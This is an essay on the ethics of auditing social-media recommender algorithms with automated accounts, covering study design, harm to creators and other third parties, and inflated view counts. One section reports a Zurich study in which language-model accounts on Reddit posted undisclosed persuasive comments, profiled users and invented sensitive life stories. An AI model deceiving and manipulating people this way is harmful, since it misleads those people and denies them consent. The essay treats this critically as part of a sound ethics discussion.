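# The research ethics of auditing platform algorithms with automated accounts

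## What automated accounts do on a live platform

Researchers study the recommendation algorithms of YouTube, TikTok, X and similar platforms by running automated accounts, which a computer program operates to imitate a human user. The research literature also calls them sock puppets, bots or agents. The accounts watch videos, like posts, follow people and reject suggestions while the researchers record what the platform recommends in response. Because this happens on the live platform, a view or a like from an automated account can change the view and like counts that everyone sees, the money a video earns and the recommendations other people receive, although none of those people agreed to take part in a study. The ethical questions are who is affected, how large the effects are, whether researchers can undo them, and whether the audit's findings are worth the harm.

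A recommender system selects which items each user sees, such as the videos on YouTube's homepage or TikTok's "For You" feed. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) distinguishes two basic designs. Collaborative filtering recommends items that similar users liked, while content-based filtering recommends items that resemble what the same user liked before. Many systems combine the two. YouTube says its system compares each person's viewing habits with those of similar viewers, and draws on watch history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and clicks on "Not interested". Comparing users matters ethically because an automated account's behaviour can, in principle, affect what a stranger is shown.

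An audit, in this setting, is a study that feeds chosen inputs to an algorithm and records its outputs to learn how it behaves, without the platform's cooperation. Companies guard their code, training data and user logs as trade secrets, so independent researchers can do little more than try inputs and observe outputs. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Even with the code, an inspector would be unlikely to find one line that causes harmful behaviour because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, such behaviour usually emerges from the whole system in operation.

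Researchers can also recruit volunteers and record what the platform shows them. Real people behave realistically, but they are expensive to recruit, and each brings a history that the researchers can neither see in full nor change. Suppose that a woman of 25 and a man of 60 receive different political posts. The platform may be responding to their ages, or to years of different clicking. With automated accounts, researchers can hold the behaviour fixed and vary one trait at a time. Morosini and colleagues write the quantity they want to measure as

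Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed, and π is a fixed way of behaving. The terms s₁ and s₀ are two values of a trait that the platform can see, such as a stated age of 55 or 25. E is the expected value, which the researchers estimate by averaging over many accounts. A panel of volunteers cannot isolate this difference, because real people's behaviour varies with their age.

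Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around and after the US presidential election of November 2024. A language model played 14 personas, built from census and survey data, with 80 accounts each. The researchers randomly gave each account either its persona's own profile or one with a different age, gender or location. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts wrote no posts. Most earlier audits relied on fixed scripts, so this design is more realistic, but it also leaves a model to choose which strangers' posts to like.

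### The steps of an audit

Researchers first choose a research question, which determines what the accounts must do. They then create the accounts, normally with no history, so that any later difference between two feeds comes from the audit and not from earlier activity.

Next, each account builds a viewing history. A recommender system has little data on a new account and sometimes recommends nothing. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tested whether reading news articles elsewhere on the web changes what YouTube suggests. The study found that the YouTube homepage showed no recommendations until a user had watched at least one video, so every simulated user began with a sports video. Even a study of behaviour outside YouTube therefore had to add views on YouTube. Such a view is an injected interaction, meaning a view, like, follow, dislike or other signal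 that exists only because the audit produced it.

The accounts then perform the action under test, while comparison accounts do something else or nothing. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined how well TikTok users can get rid of a topic. In one experiment, the researchers split accounts with identical histories of watching cooking videos into groups. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next videos in the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". Because the histories were the same, the researchers could attribute the differences to the action, allowing for chance.

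Recording recommendations can itself add interactions. TikTok videos start playing as soon as they load, so a program that only loads the feed to record it may be counted as a viewer. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), an audit with 25 accounts, collected the lists of recommended videos without playing them, to keep extra viewing from distorting the recommendations it was measuring. This also avoided adding some artificial views to the videos.

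The last step is clean-up, in which the researchers delete viewing histories and withdraw likes, dislikes and similar signals. The scientific reason for this is that an account that still carries traces of one experiment will spoil the next. There is also an ethical reason, since a withdrawn dislike should no longer count against the person who made the video. An audit can address one of these concerns without the other. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a YouTube audit from Kyrgyzstan, used each simulated user only once, which prevents carry-over between experiments without any cleaning but does not remove anything the user has left on the platform.

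Auditors have long worried that their accounts might alter the system they study. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers this almost irrelevant on a large platform, where the auditors' accounts are a tiny fraction of all users. That is a reasonable answer about the accuracy of findings, but it is less reassuring about the effect on individual creators. Accounts too few to disturb platform-wide statistics may still be noticeable on a video that few people watch.

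### Where each action leaves a trace

How much an injected interaction matters depends on where the platform records it. The platform may record it in the account's own history, the public counts, the records it uses to calculate payments, and the data it uses to train the recommender. The table covers each of these for YouTube as it worked in late 2026.

| Action | Account's own history | Public counts | Payment records | Data from which the recommender learns |
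|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Entry in the watch history | Adds to the view count | Can qualify for earnings if the user clicks or watches past the first seconds | Shapes the account's homepage; shows that a viewer chose the video |
| Watch time | Point at which viewing stopped | None beside the video; creators see totals in their analytics | Counts towards entry to revenue sharing; helps to divide subscription income | Shows whether viewers stay with the video |
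| Like | List of liked videos | Adds to the like count | No direct payment | Predicts interest in similar videos |
| Follow ("Subscribe" on YouTube) | List of subscriptions | Adds to the subscriber count | No direct payment, but counts towards entry to revenue sharing | Brings suggestions of other videos the user may like |
| Dislike | Rating stored with the account | None; creators see the exact number | No direct payment | Indicates what to avoid recommending |
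| "Not interested" | Entry in Google's My Activity page | None | No direct payment | Indicates what to avoid recommending; lowers the video's measured appeal |

The table shows where an account's actions can leave a trace, but they don't always leave one. YouTube aims for views, likes, dislikes and subscriptions to come from humans and not from programs, according to its *How engagement metrics are counted*, and it may freeze a count or discard low-quality playbacks while it checks. Something similar appears to happen on TikTok. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that after an audit, the accounts' watch histories matched almost exactly what the accounts had done, but the likes and follows were missing from most accounts.

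The entries for views reflect a change YouTube made on 24 August 2026, when it began counting a view from the first frame, even if the video starts playing by itself on the homepage (YouTube, 2026). YouTube still uses the older, stricter measure, now called an "engaged view", to determine what creators earn. A thumbnail appearing on the page does not count as a view, but an automated account can add to the public count without opening a video if the video starts to play, for instance because the cursor rests on the thumbnail.

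YouTube (2026) states that it pays creators who have joined revenue sharing 55% of the net income from advertisements on their videos' watch pages, and that it distributes part of its subscription income according to watch time and views. Likes and dislikes can affect these payments only indirectly, by changing how many people the recommender brings to a video.

That indirect route is the hardest to see from outside. YouTube sorts its signals into those about a viewer's preferences and those about how well a video performs when the system offers it to people. It lists clicks on "not interested" among the measures of a video's appeal, so negative feedback from an automated account may affect both the account's own feed and the video's standing with other viewers. The second effect would be easy to miss, because dislikes and "Not interested" look like private corrections to one's own feed.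 YouTube also made dislike counts private in 2021, partly because, it said, people were using them to organise attacks on creators. Its public explanations don't quantify either effect.

### The YouTube audit of August 2022

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) tests which of YouTube's controls best removes a topic that a user no longer wants to see. The audit involved four of the six actions in the table (views, watch time, dislikes and "Not interested"), and the researchers explained why they thought it ethically acceptable. They ran the experiment at the University of Michigan over five days in August 2022, so it describes YouTube as it was then.

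They chose four topics for which earlier researchers had compiled lists of channels: the Alt-Right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism (atheists who actively criticise religion), the American political left and the American political right. Each topic had 35 automated accounts, five for each of seven conditions. Of the 140 accounts, 139 ran successfully.

In what Liu and colleagues call the stain phase, each account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each. In the scrub phase, it repeated a single action 40 times. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage, and the top ten beside a video, at the start, between the phases and at the end. The seven conditions had very different effects on the homepage:

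| Condition | What the account did, 40 times | Average change in unwanted homepage recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Refreshed the homepage | +32% |
| Watch neutral | Watched a video from a politically neutral news outlet | −38% |
| Delete | Removed the latest video from its watch history | −77% |
| Dislike | Disliked a video from the stain phase | −45% |
| Not interested | Clicked "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% |
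| No channel | Clicked "Don't recommend channel" on a recommended video | −49% |
| Dislike recommended | Opened a recommended video and disliked it | −30% |

An account could reject a recommendation only if the homepage showed a video from one of the listed channels. Otherwise, the account refreshed the page, so 40 repetitions could produce fewer than 40 clicks.

Some details of the design matter for its effects on creators. For each topic, the researchers drew five lists of videos and gave each list to one account in every condition. This kept the comparison fair, because all the conditions started from the same viewing, but seven accounts therefore worked through each list. The average run took less than six hours, or under nine minutes per video. All the accounts used a browser with an ad blocker. Liu and colleagues mention the blocker only as a technical setting, but it also affects payment,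 because a video shown without advertisements earns no advertising income to share with its creator. At the end of its run, each account cleared its entire YouTube activity, including its dislikes and "Not interested" clicks, to leave a clean history for the next audit, though this may not have removed every effect on the platform.

Watching videos on a topic had raised its share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%, depending on the topic. Using "Not interested" then cut that share from 18% to nothing for the Alt-Right, from 42% to 2% for antitheism, from 28% to 10% for the political left and from 26% to 2% for the political right. The 88% in the table is the average of those four relative falls. Each percentage is based on only about 50 recommendations (five accounts, ten each), so the direction, which was the same in all four topics, is more certain than the exact values. No action had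 a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video. In a companion survey of American adults, Liu and colleagues found that about 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

The finding has also held up reasonably well on TikTok, where Kaplan and colleagues measured a fall from 30.5% to 4.75%, a reduction of 84%. They found that when accounts stopped rejecting a topic and started watching it again, the topic often came back, though less often after "Not Interested" than after skipping.

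Liu and colleagues close their paper with an ethical statement. Programs did the watching, so no human participant had to sit through extremist videos. They accept, however, that heavy viewing could make a topic more popular on YouTube, and that dislikes could push creators' videos down in the recommendations and so reduce their advertising income. Against these possible harms they make five claims:

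- The accounts together injected at most three negative interactions per video, a category in which Liu and colleagues include deletions from watch history. They expect this to be small beside the number of genuine interactions.
- The average run lasted less than six hours, so any effect of the negative interactions was short-lived.
- Each account cleared all its revertible actions at the end, so that the effect was also "fully reversed".
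- The audit permanently altered total views and total watch time, but by an amount that was "minuscule" next to authentic viewing.
- All YouTube users stand to gain from knowing how to remove unwanted recommendations, and this benefit outweighs the "minimal harms".

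## Who can be harmed without having agreed

Research ethics rules mainly protect human subjects, the people a study collects information about. Liu and colleagues' accounts disliked videos, which could have reduced the creators' audiences, but those creators were probably not human subjects in this sense. What researchers owe such people, if anything, therefore depends on ideas that are undeveloped in the usual rules.

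### Human subjects and third parties

In the United States, research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund has to follow the Common Rule, a regulation that the agencies share. The text published by the Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (HHS, 2018), defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does at least one of two things:

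- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information that identifies the person.

Interaction means communication or interpersonal contact. Intervention covers physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Information is private if it concerns behaviour that people can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record. It is also private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record.

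Suppose an automated account watches a public cooking video and dislikes it. The researchers record the video's title and creator, which are not private. The dislike arguably manipulates the creator's environment, since it appears in her statistics and may affect how often YouTube recommends the video. But under the definition, an intervention makes someone a human subject only if it yields information about that person. The creator is not a human subject, because the researchers learn from the dislike only what YouTube shows the account next. She would become one if they measured whether she posted less after the dislikes, or if they sent her a questionnaire. A study can therefore harm someone who is not a human subject, because the definition depends on what researchers learn about a person and not on whether the study harms them.

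The audited party is the organisation whose algorithm the researchers study, usually the company that runs the platform. A company cannot be a human subject because it is not a living individual. A third party is anyone other than the researchers and the audited party whom the audit may affect without their consent. Third parties can include creators, advertisers and other users.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health department, prefers "non-subjects" in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It avoids "bystander" because the word suggests someone physically present, and "third party" because it may suggest someone who matters less. Other writers use "third party" without implying that the person matters less, and a third party's injury can be as serious as a subject's.

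Computer security researchers found the human-subject definition too narrow some time ago. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the principles of medical research ethics to research on information technology. It points out that computers often stand between researchers and the people they affect, so a study aimed at a machine can harm users the researchers never meet. It therefore proposes asking whether research has "human-harming potential", not only whether it involves human subjects. It advises researchers to start by listing everyone with a stake in the work, including people it affects without targeting them. Its own list includes users, network owners, the police, criminals who might exploit the results, and society at large. The report is non-binding guidance, but its question suits the cooking video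 better than the Common Rule's does, because it makes researchers consider what the dislike might do to the creator.

*Ethical Considerations when Employing Fake Identities in OSN for Research* (Elovici, Fire and colleagues, 2013) gives a shorter list of three affected parties for studies of online social networks, including those that use fake accounts. The network's users may lose privacy or spend time on requests from people who do not exist. The network's operator may see its terms of service broken, its storage and computing power wasted and its statistics distorted. Advertisers and investors may be misled about how popular the network is, or find that their advertisements reach fewer real people than they thought. The list has no separate entry for creators, although someone who makes a living from a video channel can lose income as well as time and privacy. Counting creators among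 the users was natural in 2013, with Facebook as the main example.

### An exempt audit of TikTok

*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) describes an audit from the summer of 2021 that falls into this gap. Boeker and Urman ran automated accounts in pairs. In the experiments on user behaviour, one account liked posts, followed creators or watched some videos for longer, while the other only scrolled through the same number of posts. A typical scenario took about 20 runs. Over 39 completed scenarios, which also covered language and location, they recorded 30,436 posts by 21,278 creators. Following a creator changed an account's feed more than liking posts or watching videos for longer.

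The researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that the accounts interacted with creators by liking and following. They write that these interactions were marginal, non-intrusive and "completely harmless" because there were only a few accounts. According to an official checklist, the study was exempt from review by the University of Zurich's Human Subjects Committee.

The exemption from human-subjects review is understandable, because Boeker and Urman studied TikTok's feed and collected data on creators only as part of its contents. But an exemption is weak evidence that a study is harmless, since a study can qualify without anyone estimating its effects on third parties. The statement's only argument for harmlessness is the small number of accounts, and the audit did not measure any effect on creators.

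The conclusion is probably right for most of the creators, but "completely" is too strong because nobody measured the effect. Creators usually welcome a stray like or a new follower, if they notice it at all. However, in their review of earlier research, Boeker and Urman report a hypothesis that TikTok first shows a new video to a small group of users, then to a larger group each time its likes, views, shares and comments pass a threshold. If so, an automated account in the first group could matter far more than one that likes a video with a million views.

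### What researchers owe to third parties

Medical researchers have had to think about third parties for much longer. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed men with syphilis and left them untreated, which put their sexual partners at risk. SACHRP recounts that from 1975 the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had not been subjects of the study but had probably caught syphilis because of it.

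Philosophers and bioethicists have since disagreed about who should protect such people. In 2006 the bioethicists Resnik and Sharp argued that the general duty to avoid doing harm requires review boards to consider third parties, at least those the research directly affects. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, replied that review boards are the wrong bodies for the task, though he did not think third parties deserve less protection than subjects. A competent adult subject normally knows of the risk, agrees to it and may get something in return, while a third party may face "an unknown and uncompensated risk that she cannot escape". Because consent cannot protect third parties, Hausman concludes that other safeguards should presumably be stricter.

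That describes a creator's position in an audit quite well. She does not know the audit is happening, cannot opt out and receives nothing for it, except perhaps a share in what the public learns. Her case differs from Hausman's medical examples in the size of the harm, which may be a few lost viewers rather than an infection.

Hausman also separates process-related risks, which come from carrying out the research, from outcome-related risks, which come from its findings. A vaccine trial poses a process-related risk if a volunteer might infect a relative, and a genetic study poses an outcome-related risk if its results reveal that a volunteer's relatives are prone to a disease. Audits pose both kinds. A dislike from an automated account poses a process-related risk to the video's creator. Publishing the finding that "Not interested" removes a topic better than "Dislike" does poses an outcome-related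 risk, because viewers who learn of it may use that button and stop seeing certain creators. Those creators have much less to complain about than the creator of the disliked video, because viewers are entitled to stop watching and the research only told them how, whereas the automated dislike did not reflect any viewer's choice.

SACHRP proposes sorting harms to third parties by how probable, severe, and foreseeable they are, and by how directly they follow from the research, which it calls causal proximity. If a volunteer in an infection study passes the disease to a family member, the harm is proximal. If the family member then has a rare toxic reaction to an unusual treatment, that harm is remote because it follows from the treatment. SACHRP would have review boards ignore remote harms, as well as harms no more likely or serious than the ordinary risks of daily life.

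One of the most direct effects of an audit is that an injected dislike appears in a creator's statistics. A drop in recommendations is less direct and depends on how the platform weighs the signal, and lost income is less direct still. But if the recommender lowers a video's ranking in response to dislikes, it does so automatically, without anyone making a new decision, so it would be hard to dismiss the loss as remote. Researchers have a better defence if they argue that the harm stays within the threshold of ordinary risk. Creators receive dislikes and see their traffic rise and fall all the time, and one more dislike is seldom unusual. But what is ordinary differs between creators. Three dislikes would make little difference among the reactions to a popular news clip but might be the only ones a beginner's video ever gets.

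US regulations offer little guidance on this. After serving on an expert panel that considered a trial in which volunteers would be deliberately infected, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues found in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that existing rules and oversight deal poorly with risks to bystanders. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) explains that US standards set no specific limit on the risks researchers may impose on non-participants and do not require non-participants' consent. It reports that the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the apparent moral equality of participants and bystanders.

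Protecting people from a study's risks may not require treating them as research subjects. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* (2019) argues that the partners of people who interrupt their HIV treatment for a study should be protected without being treated as subjects, because being at risk from a study is different from being studied. *Who is the research subject in cluster randomized trials in health research?* (2011) counts people as subjects if an investigator deliberately manipulates their environment for research purposes, but not if the study affects them only indirectly.

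Audits fit awkwardly into that scheme. On balance, it seems more accurate to call the creator of a video used in an audit a third party than a subject. The researcher deliberately has the account press "Dislike" on her video, which resembles an intervention on her, but the aim is to change the account's own feed, and the researcher does not need her to lose any viewers. Her claim not to be harmed is the same either way, but calling her a subject would suggest that the audit was about her and would bring in consent procedures that could be impossible to carry out for thousands of creators.

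### Landlords, employers and platforms

Social scientists carried out audits decades before recommendation algorithms existed. In an American experiment of the early 1970s, pairs of testers visited 25 apartment houses with the same story about looking for a home. White pairs heard in 80% of cases that an apartment was available, while pairs from ethnic minorities heard this in less than half. In another common design, researchers send employers invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the replies.

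In audits of housing and hiring discrimination, landlords show flats to people who will never rent them, and employers read applications from people who do not exist. Researchers deceive both groups without their consent and often never tell them. Telling them afterwards isn't obviously kinder, since a recruiter might be upset to learn that she had passed over a minority candidate, or might face legal trouble. Social scientists still generally accept such audits because the burden on each person is small, discrimination is a serious wrong, and there is often no other reliable way to document it.

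Employees can also be harmed. *Journalists, district attorneys and researchers* (2015) discusses two health care studies, one of specialist medical practices and one of hospitals' cost data. Neither counted as having human subjects. But if the practices had been identified and fined, their front-office staff might have been reprimanded or lost their jobs, and hospital managers could have disciplined the staff who supplied the data. British market researchers have a guideline that a "mystery shopping" exercise must not harm the competitor's staff or organisation.

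Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan has argued that online audits should be less controversial than audits of landlords and employers. Sandvig had challenged the US law that could make it a crime to break a website's terms of service, and in March 2020 a federal court concluded that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites was not a crime. In a 2021 keynote lecture calling for a broader right to audit, Sandvig argued that a fake enquiry takes up a noticeable amount of a landlord's or employer's working time, whereas a large platform has vast resources and would probably not notice the auditors. Online audits could also bring greater benefits, in Sandvig's view, because a biased algorithm can affect far more people than a biased landlord. Sandvig added that researchers act in the public interest when they collect this evidence.

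Aleksandra Urman, who had co-written the TikTok audit, replied with Ivan Smirnov and Jana Lasser that this comparison leaves out the platform's users. They support a right to audit, but point out that online researchers may leave more traces than offline ones, some of them permanent, such as fake posts, and so change the platform for its users. They also do not accept that researchers can be trusted to speak for users, because researchers draw salaries and build careers on their findings, and what helps a career may not help a user.

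The reply shows a weakness in the analogy. In an offline audit, the landlord is both the audited party and the person harmed, so an estimate of the landlord's lost time covers most of the harm. In an online audit, TikTok is the audited party, but a creator or another user may be harmed. Even if Sandvig is right that the company loses next to nothing, the creator's loss is still an open question.

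Offline audits also do some lasting harm, because an employer never gets back the ten minutes spent on a false CV. But a fake post, unlike a false CV, may stay on display for others to read, and Liu and colleagues conceded that their audit permanently changed view totals. A permanent change can still be trivial. Most creators would presumably rather receive one artificial view than spend ten minutes interviewing a fictitious job candidate.

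Urman, Smirnov and Lasser suggest comparing the changes an audit makes to a platform with those that other people regularly make to it. Researchers who buy an advertisement to test how a platform targets it add one more to the many that a user sees in a session, which is unlikely to do much harm. Their test is close to SACHRP's threshold of ordinary risk and has the same limitation where a creator's audience is small.

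### Cases that test the definition

The most common third party is the creator whose video serves as the stimulus. Researchers choose the video deliberately, often because other researchers have already labelled its channel as political, extremist or misleading. The creator is not the subject of the study, because an audit of YouTube's controls uses the channel as an input and tests what YouTube does with it. The creator's views, even white nationalist ones, cannot justify the penalty of a few dislikes, because the automated account follows a script and does not judge the video's content. The same script would have penalised the political left, the political right and the atheists in Liu and colleagues' sample in the same way. Creators on a published list may also have their videos used in one audit after another, because later researchers reuse the lists of earlier ones.

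An advertiser is usually a company, so it would not be a human subject under any reading of the Common Rule. It can still be a third party to the research, since it may pay to show an advertisement to an automated account. *The Menlo Report* allows that organisations may warrant different consideration from individuals. Neither a multinational nor a local shop agreed to fund research, but a multinational that pays for a few wasted views has a weaker complaint than a shop with a small budget.

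A user whom an automated account follows differs from both of these, because the account has singled out that person, who may well notice. The user may look at the account's profile, follow it back or feel encouraged by a growing audience. If the researchers record only the recommendations that come afterwards, the user is a third party, but if they record whether the user follows back, the user becomes a human subject, because the researchers are obtaining information about a living person through something very like interaction. The same happens on a platform where accepting a request gives the account access to posts meant for friends, since these posts can be private information. Elovici and colleagues add that one person's acceptance may also reveal data about that person's friends, who received no request.

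Suppose next that researchers test how quickly a platform removes abuse by posting insults in a self-help forum for people with eating disorders. The audit is of the platform's moderation system, and the forum's members are third parties if the researchers only time the removal. But many platforms rely on users to report abuse, and a study that measures those reports also collects information about the members. Either way, researchers can't use the usual defence of audits, that their effect is too small to matter. Liu and colleagues could say that a few dislikes are lost among genuine ones, but one cruel message can hurt the person who reads it however many other messages there are. Deleting it afterwards would protect only later readers. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser give a similar example, in which a test of moderation exposes a vulnerable group to content unlike anything it normally sees there.

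Later researchers are unusual third parties because they share a profession with the people who may harm them. If an audit is too conspicuous, users can learn to recognise test accounts and behave differently around them, and a platform that discovers one audit may become more suspicious of the next. These harms are fairly remote in SACHRP's terms because they depend on how other people choose to react. Contamination is more direct, and Elovici and colleagues warn that one group's fake profiles can distort the results of another group that takes them for real users. For example, a team studying how a video became popular would have no way to know that some of the viewers were another team's test accounts.

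### Accounts that watch and accounts that speak

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used automated accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to test how persuasive arguments by language models are in a real discussion. The forum had about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments without revealing that a model had written them or that a study was under way.

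The experiment compared three ways of writing a reply. Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from earlier posts, to tailor the reply to that person. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers measured whether the poster awarded a delta. In a draft of their results, they reported that the model's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments.

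Some of the comments included invented life stories. One account posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers informed the forum's moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April.

The moderators objected that nobody had consented to the manipulation, that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments, and that the researchers had profiled people and lied to them about sensitive experiences. They also argued that the study didn't need to be done this way, since OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness using past discussions from the same forum, without posting there.

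The researchers admitted breaking the rule on AI-generated comments. They said in their defence that a person had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted, that the study would not have worked if users had known about it, and that the danger of AI-driven persuasion made the question important enough to justify the breach. An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project. The university at first considered the risks minimal and saw no sufficient reason to suppress the results, though it issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter review. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish.

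The researchers were studying people, not Reddit's algorithm, so this was not an audit. The people who had posted the opinions were research subjects rather than third parties. The accounts communicated with them, and the researchers recorded whether they changed their minds, which fits the first part of the Common Rule's definition of a human subject almost word for word, although the rule is American and the study was Swiss. Most of the controversy was therefore about ordinary human-subjects research without consent. The third parties were the other members who read the comments. A rape survivor may have read the invented survivor's story and believed it, and the count of deltas would not have shown that.

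The objections apply only partly to audits. An account that silently watches videos on YouTube misrepresents itself to the company and slightly distorts its statistics, but it does not tell anyone a story, build a profile of a stranger or try to change a person's mind. It can affect creators only through numbers and rankings. Such an account may well be harmless, but researchers would have to show this by estimating its effects. In the Reddit experiment, most of the wrong was done once people had been deceived, whether or not anyone came to harm.

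Likes and follows lie between the two. A person who receives a like normally assumes that another person enjoyed what they wrote, but in Morosini and colleagues' audit of X, a language model chose what to like. This is a much smaller deception than a false story of rape, but users may mind it more than researchers expect. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports from a study of public attitudes to social-media experiments that many users find it ethically troubling when researchers deploy bots or send private messages. Nearly 40% valued transparency most, ahead of the research's purpose or effects. An audit with undisclosed accounts falls short of that standard even if it harms no one, although researchers can disclose it afterwards.

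Researchers can sometimes avoid contacting strangers without losing much information. Elovici and colleagues compare two studies that used fake Facebook profiles to map the staff of organisations. One used passive profiles that only read public pages, while the other sent friend requests to employees. The friend requests uncovered up to 13.55% more employees and up to 18.29% more of the informal links between them. Both studies identified the people in leading roles about equally well, so the researchers did not need to contact employees for that purpose.

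## When artificial views change public counts and popularity

An automated account that contacts nobody still adds views to the videos it watches. Liu and colleagues considered the increase in their audit too small to matter. That is a good defence for a video with a million views but a weaker one for a video with two hundred. How much weaker depends on what the platform counts as a view, how long it leaves an artificial view in the count, and whether people and recommender systems respond to small differences in popularity.

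### What platforms count as a view

YouTube long required a minimum amount of viewing before it counted a playback, but never published the figure, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). The often-quoted 30 seconds comes from YouTube's rules on advertisements, which PPC Land says never applied to ordinary viewing of long videos. YouTube dropped the minimum for Shorts, its short vertical videos, on 31 March 2025, and for all other formats in August 2026.

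Other platforms count views in a similar way. Instagram announced in August 2024 that it would record a view whenever an item starts to play or appears on a user's screen, according to Tubefilter's *Views, views, views* (2024). The rule covers photographs as well as videos, so an automated account can add a view just by scrolling. TikTok counts both plays and replays.

Under these rules, more of an audit's routine work adds to public view counts. In Liu and colleagues' audit, each account opened the first video on its list three times just to record the recommendations beside it, so the seven accounts that shared a list loaded that video about 21 times in total. Some of those visits may have been too short to count in 2022, but today each would count if the video began to play.

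The new rule also makes totals harder to compare. YouTube applies it only from the date of the change, so an older video's total combines views counted under the stricter and looser rules. YouTube says the change does not affect recommendations, so a one-second play may raise only the public count, while an account that watches for five minutes also adds to the data the recommender learns from.

### Views that YouTube removes later

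YouTube sometimes removes views it has already counted. In December 2012 it deleted two billion views from the channels of record companies such as Universal and Sony. At that time it checked views for spam immediately after they occurred. In 2014 YouTube announced in *Keeping YouTube Views Authentic* that it would also re-examine counts periodically and remove fraudulent views as new evidence appeared. It expected this to affect no more than "a minuscule fraction of videos".

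*Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues, 2022) found that removals were far more common than that. The researchers followed 270,133 videos from 1,064 French news and politics channels between January 2021 and May 2022, recording each video's view count every hour for a week after publication. YouTube does not report the views it removes, so they looked for hours in which a count fell. This method misses any hour in which new views outnumbered the removed ones. When they recorded the view counts of about a thousand other videos every five minutes, they found that hourly counts alone would have missed 66% of the removed views. They trained a classifier to detect the hidden removals, which reduced the missed share to 36%, so their totals are probably still too low.

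The researchers detected removals on 90% of the channels and 61% of the videos. YouTube had removed about 22.5 million views, or 0.5% of the total on average, but more than 80% of these came from a fifth of the videos. On the 20 most viewed channels, mostly broadcasters and newspapers, removals equalled 0.1% to 1.3% of real views. On some channels with much smaller audiences, mainly those of individual YouTubers, they reached 40%, though the most heavily corrected channels still averaged about half a million views over the period.

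Castaldo and colleagues call the removed views "fake", which is probably too strong for some of them. YouTube discards low-quality playbacks, including those from streaming one video in several tabs, which a person can do without meaning to inflate a count.

The timing of YouTube's view-count corrections matters more for audits than the totals do. YouTube made most of its corrections in the late afternoon, apparently in one daily round. Only about 10% of corrections came before a video had received 80% of its real views, and 54% came after it had stopped receiving them. If YouTube treats an audit's views the same way, it will usually remove them after most of the audience has seen the inflated count. Researchers therefore can't rely on the platform to undo the effect. A late correction may also trouble the creator, who sees the total fall without being told why. Payment depends on a different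 count, and Marciel and colleagues found in 2016 that YouTube may count views for payment that it removes from public display.

Castaldo and colleagues also found that channels with more real views had more removed views. They raise the possibility that fake views make a channel more popular, but say they cannot establish which came first, because they know when YouTube removed the views but not when the views occurred. The correlation could also arise if a fairly steady fraction of all playbacks failed YouTube's checks, whatever the reason, since removed views rose almost in proportion to real ones. The study is good evidence that YouTube corrects view counts late, but not that artificial views attract real ones.

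### The argument from a negligible share

Liu and colleagues' defence of the added views can be set out in four steps:

1. The audit adds only a few views to any one video.
2. The videos already have a great many genuine views.
3. The artificial views are therefore a tiny share of the total.
4. They therefore affect nobody.

With seven accounts to a list, a typical video received roughly seven views. If a video has V genuine views and an audit adds k, the artificial share is

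share = k / (V + k)

Seven artificial views make up 0.0007% of the total for a video with a million genuine views, 0.07% for one with 10,000, and 3.4% for one with 200. These are upper estimates, since YouTube may have discarded some of the seven.

The videos' popularity is harder to check because Liu and colleagues give no view counts. Earlier researchers had listed these channels for studies of political influence, so many of the channels probably had large audiences. But an average view count would not show whether every video was popular enough for seven views to be trivial, since they could be trivial for 39 videos on a list and noticeable for the fortieth.

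Artificial views may also need to be compared with a video's recent views rather than its lifetime total. All 35 accounts for a topic ran in parallel, and the average run took less than six hours, so the seven views on a video probably arrived within about a day. If an old video has 100,000 views but now attracts only ten a day, seven artificial views are 0.007% of its lifetime total but 41% of that day's views. Which figure matters depends on how heavily the recommender weights recent activity, and YouTube does not publish that.

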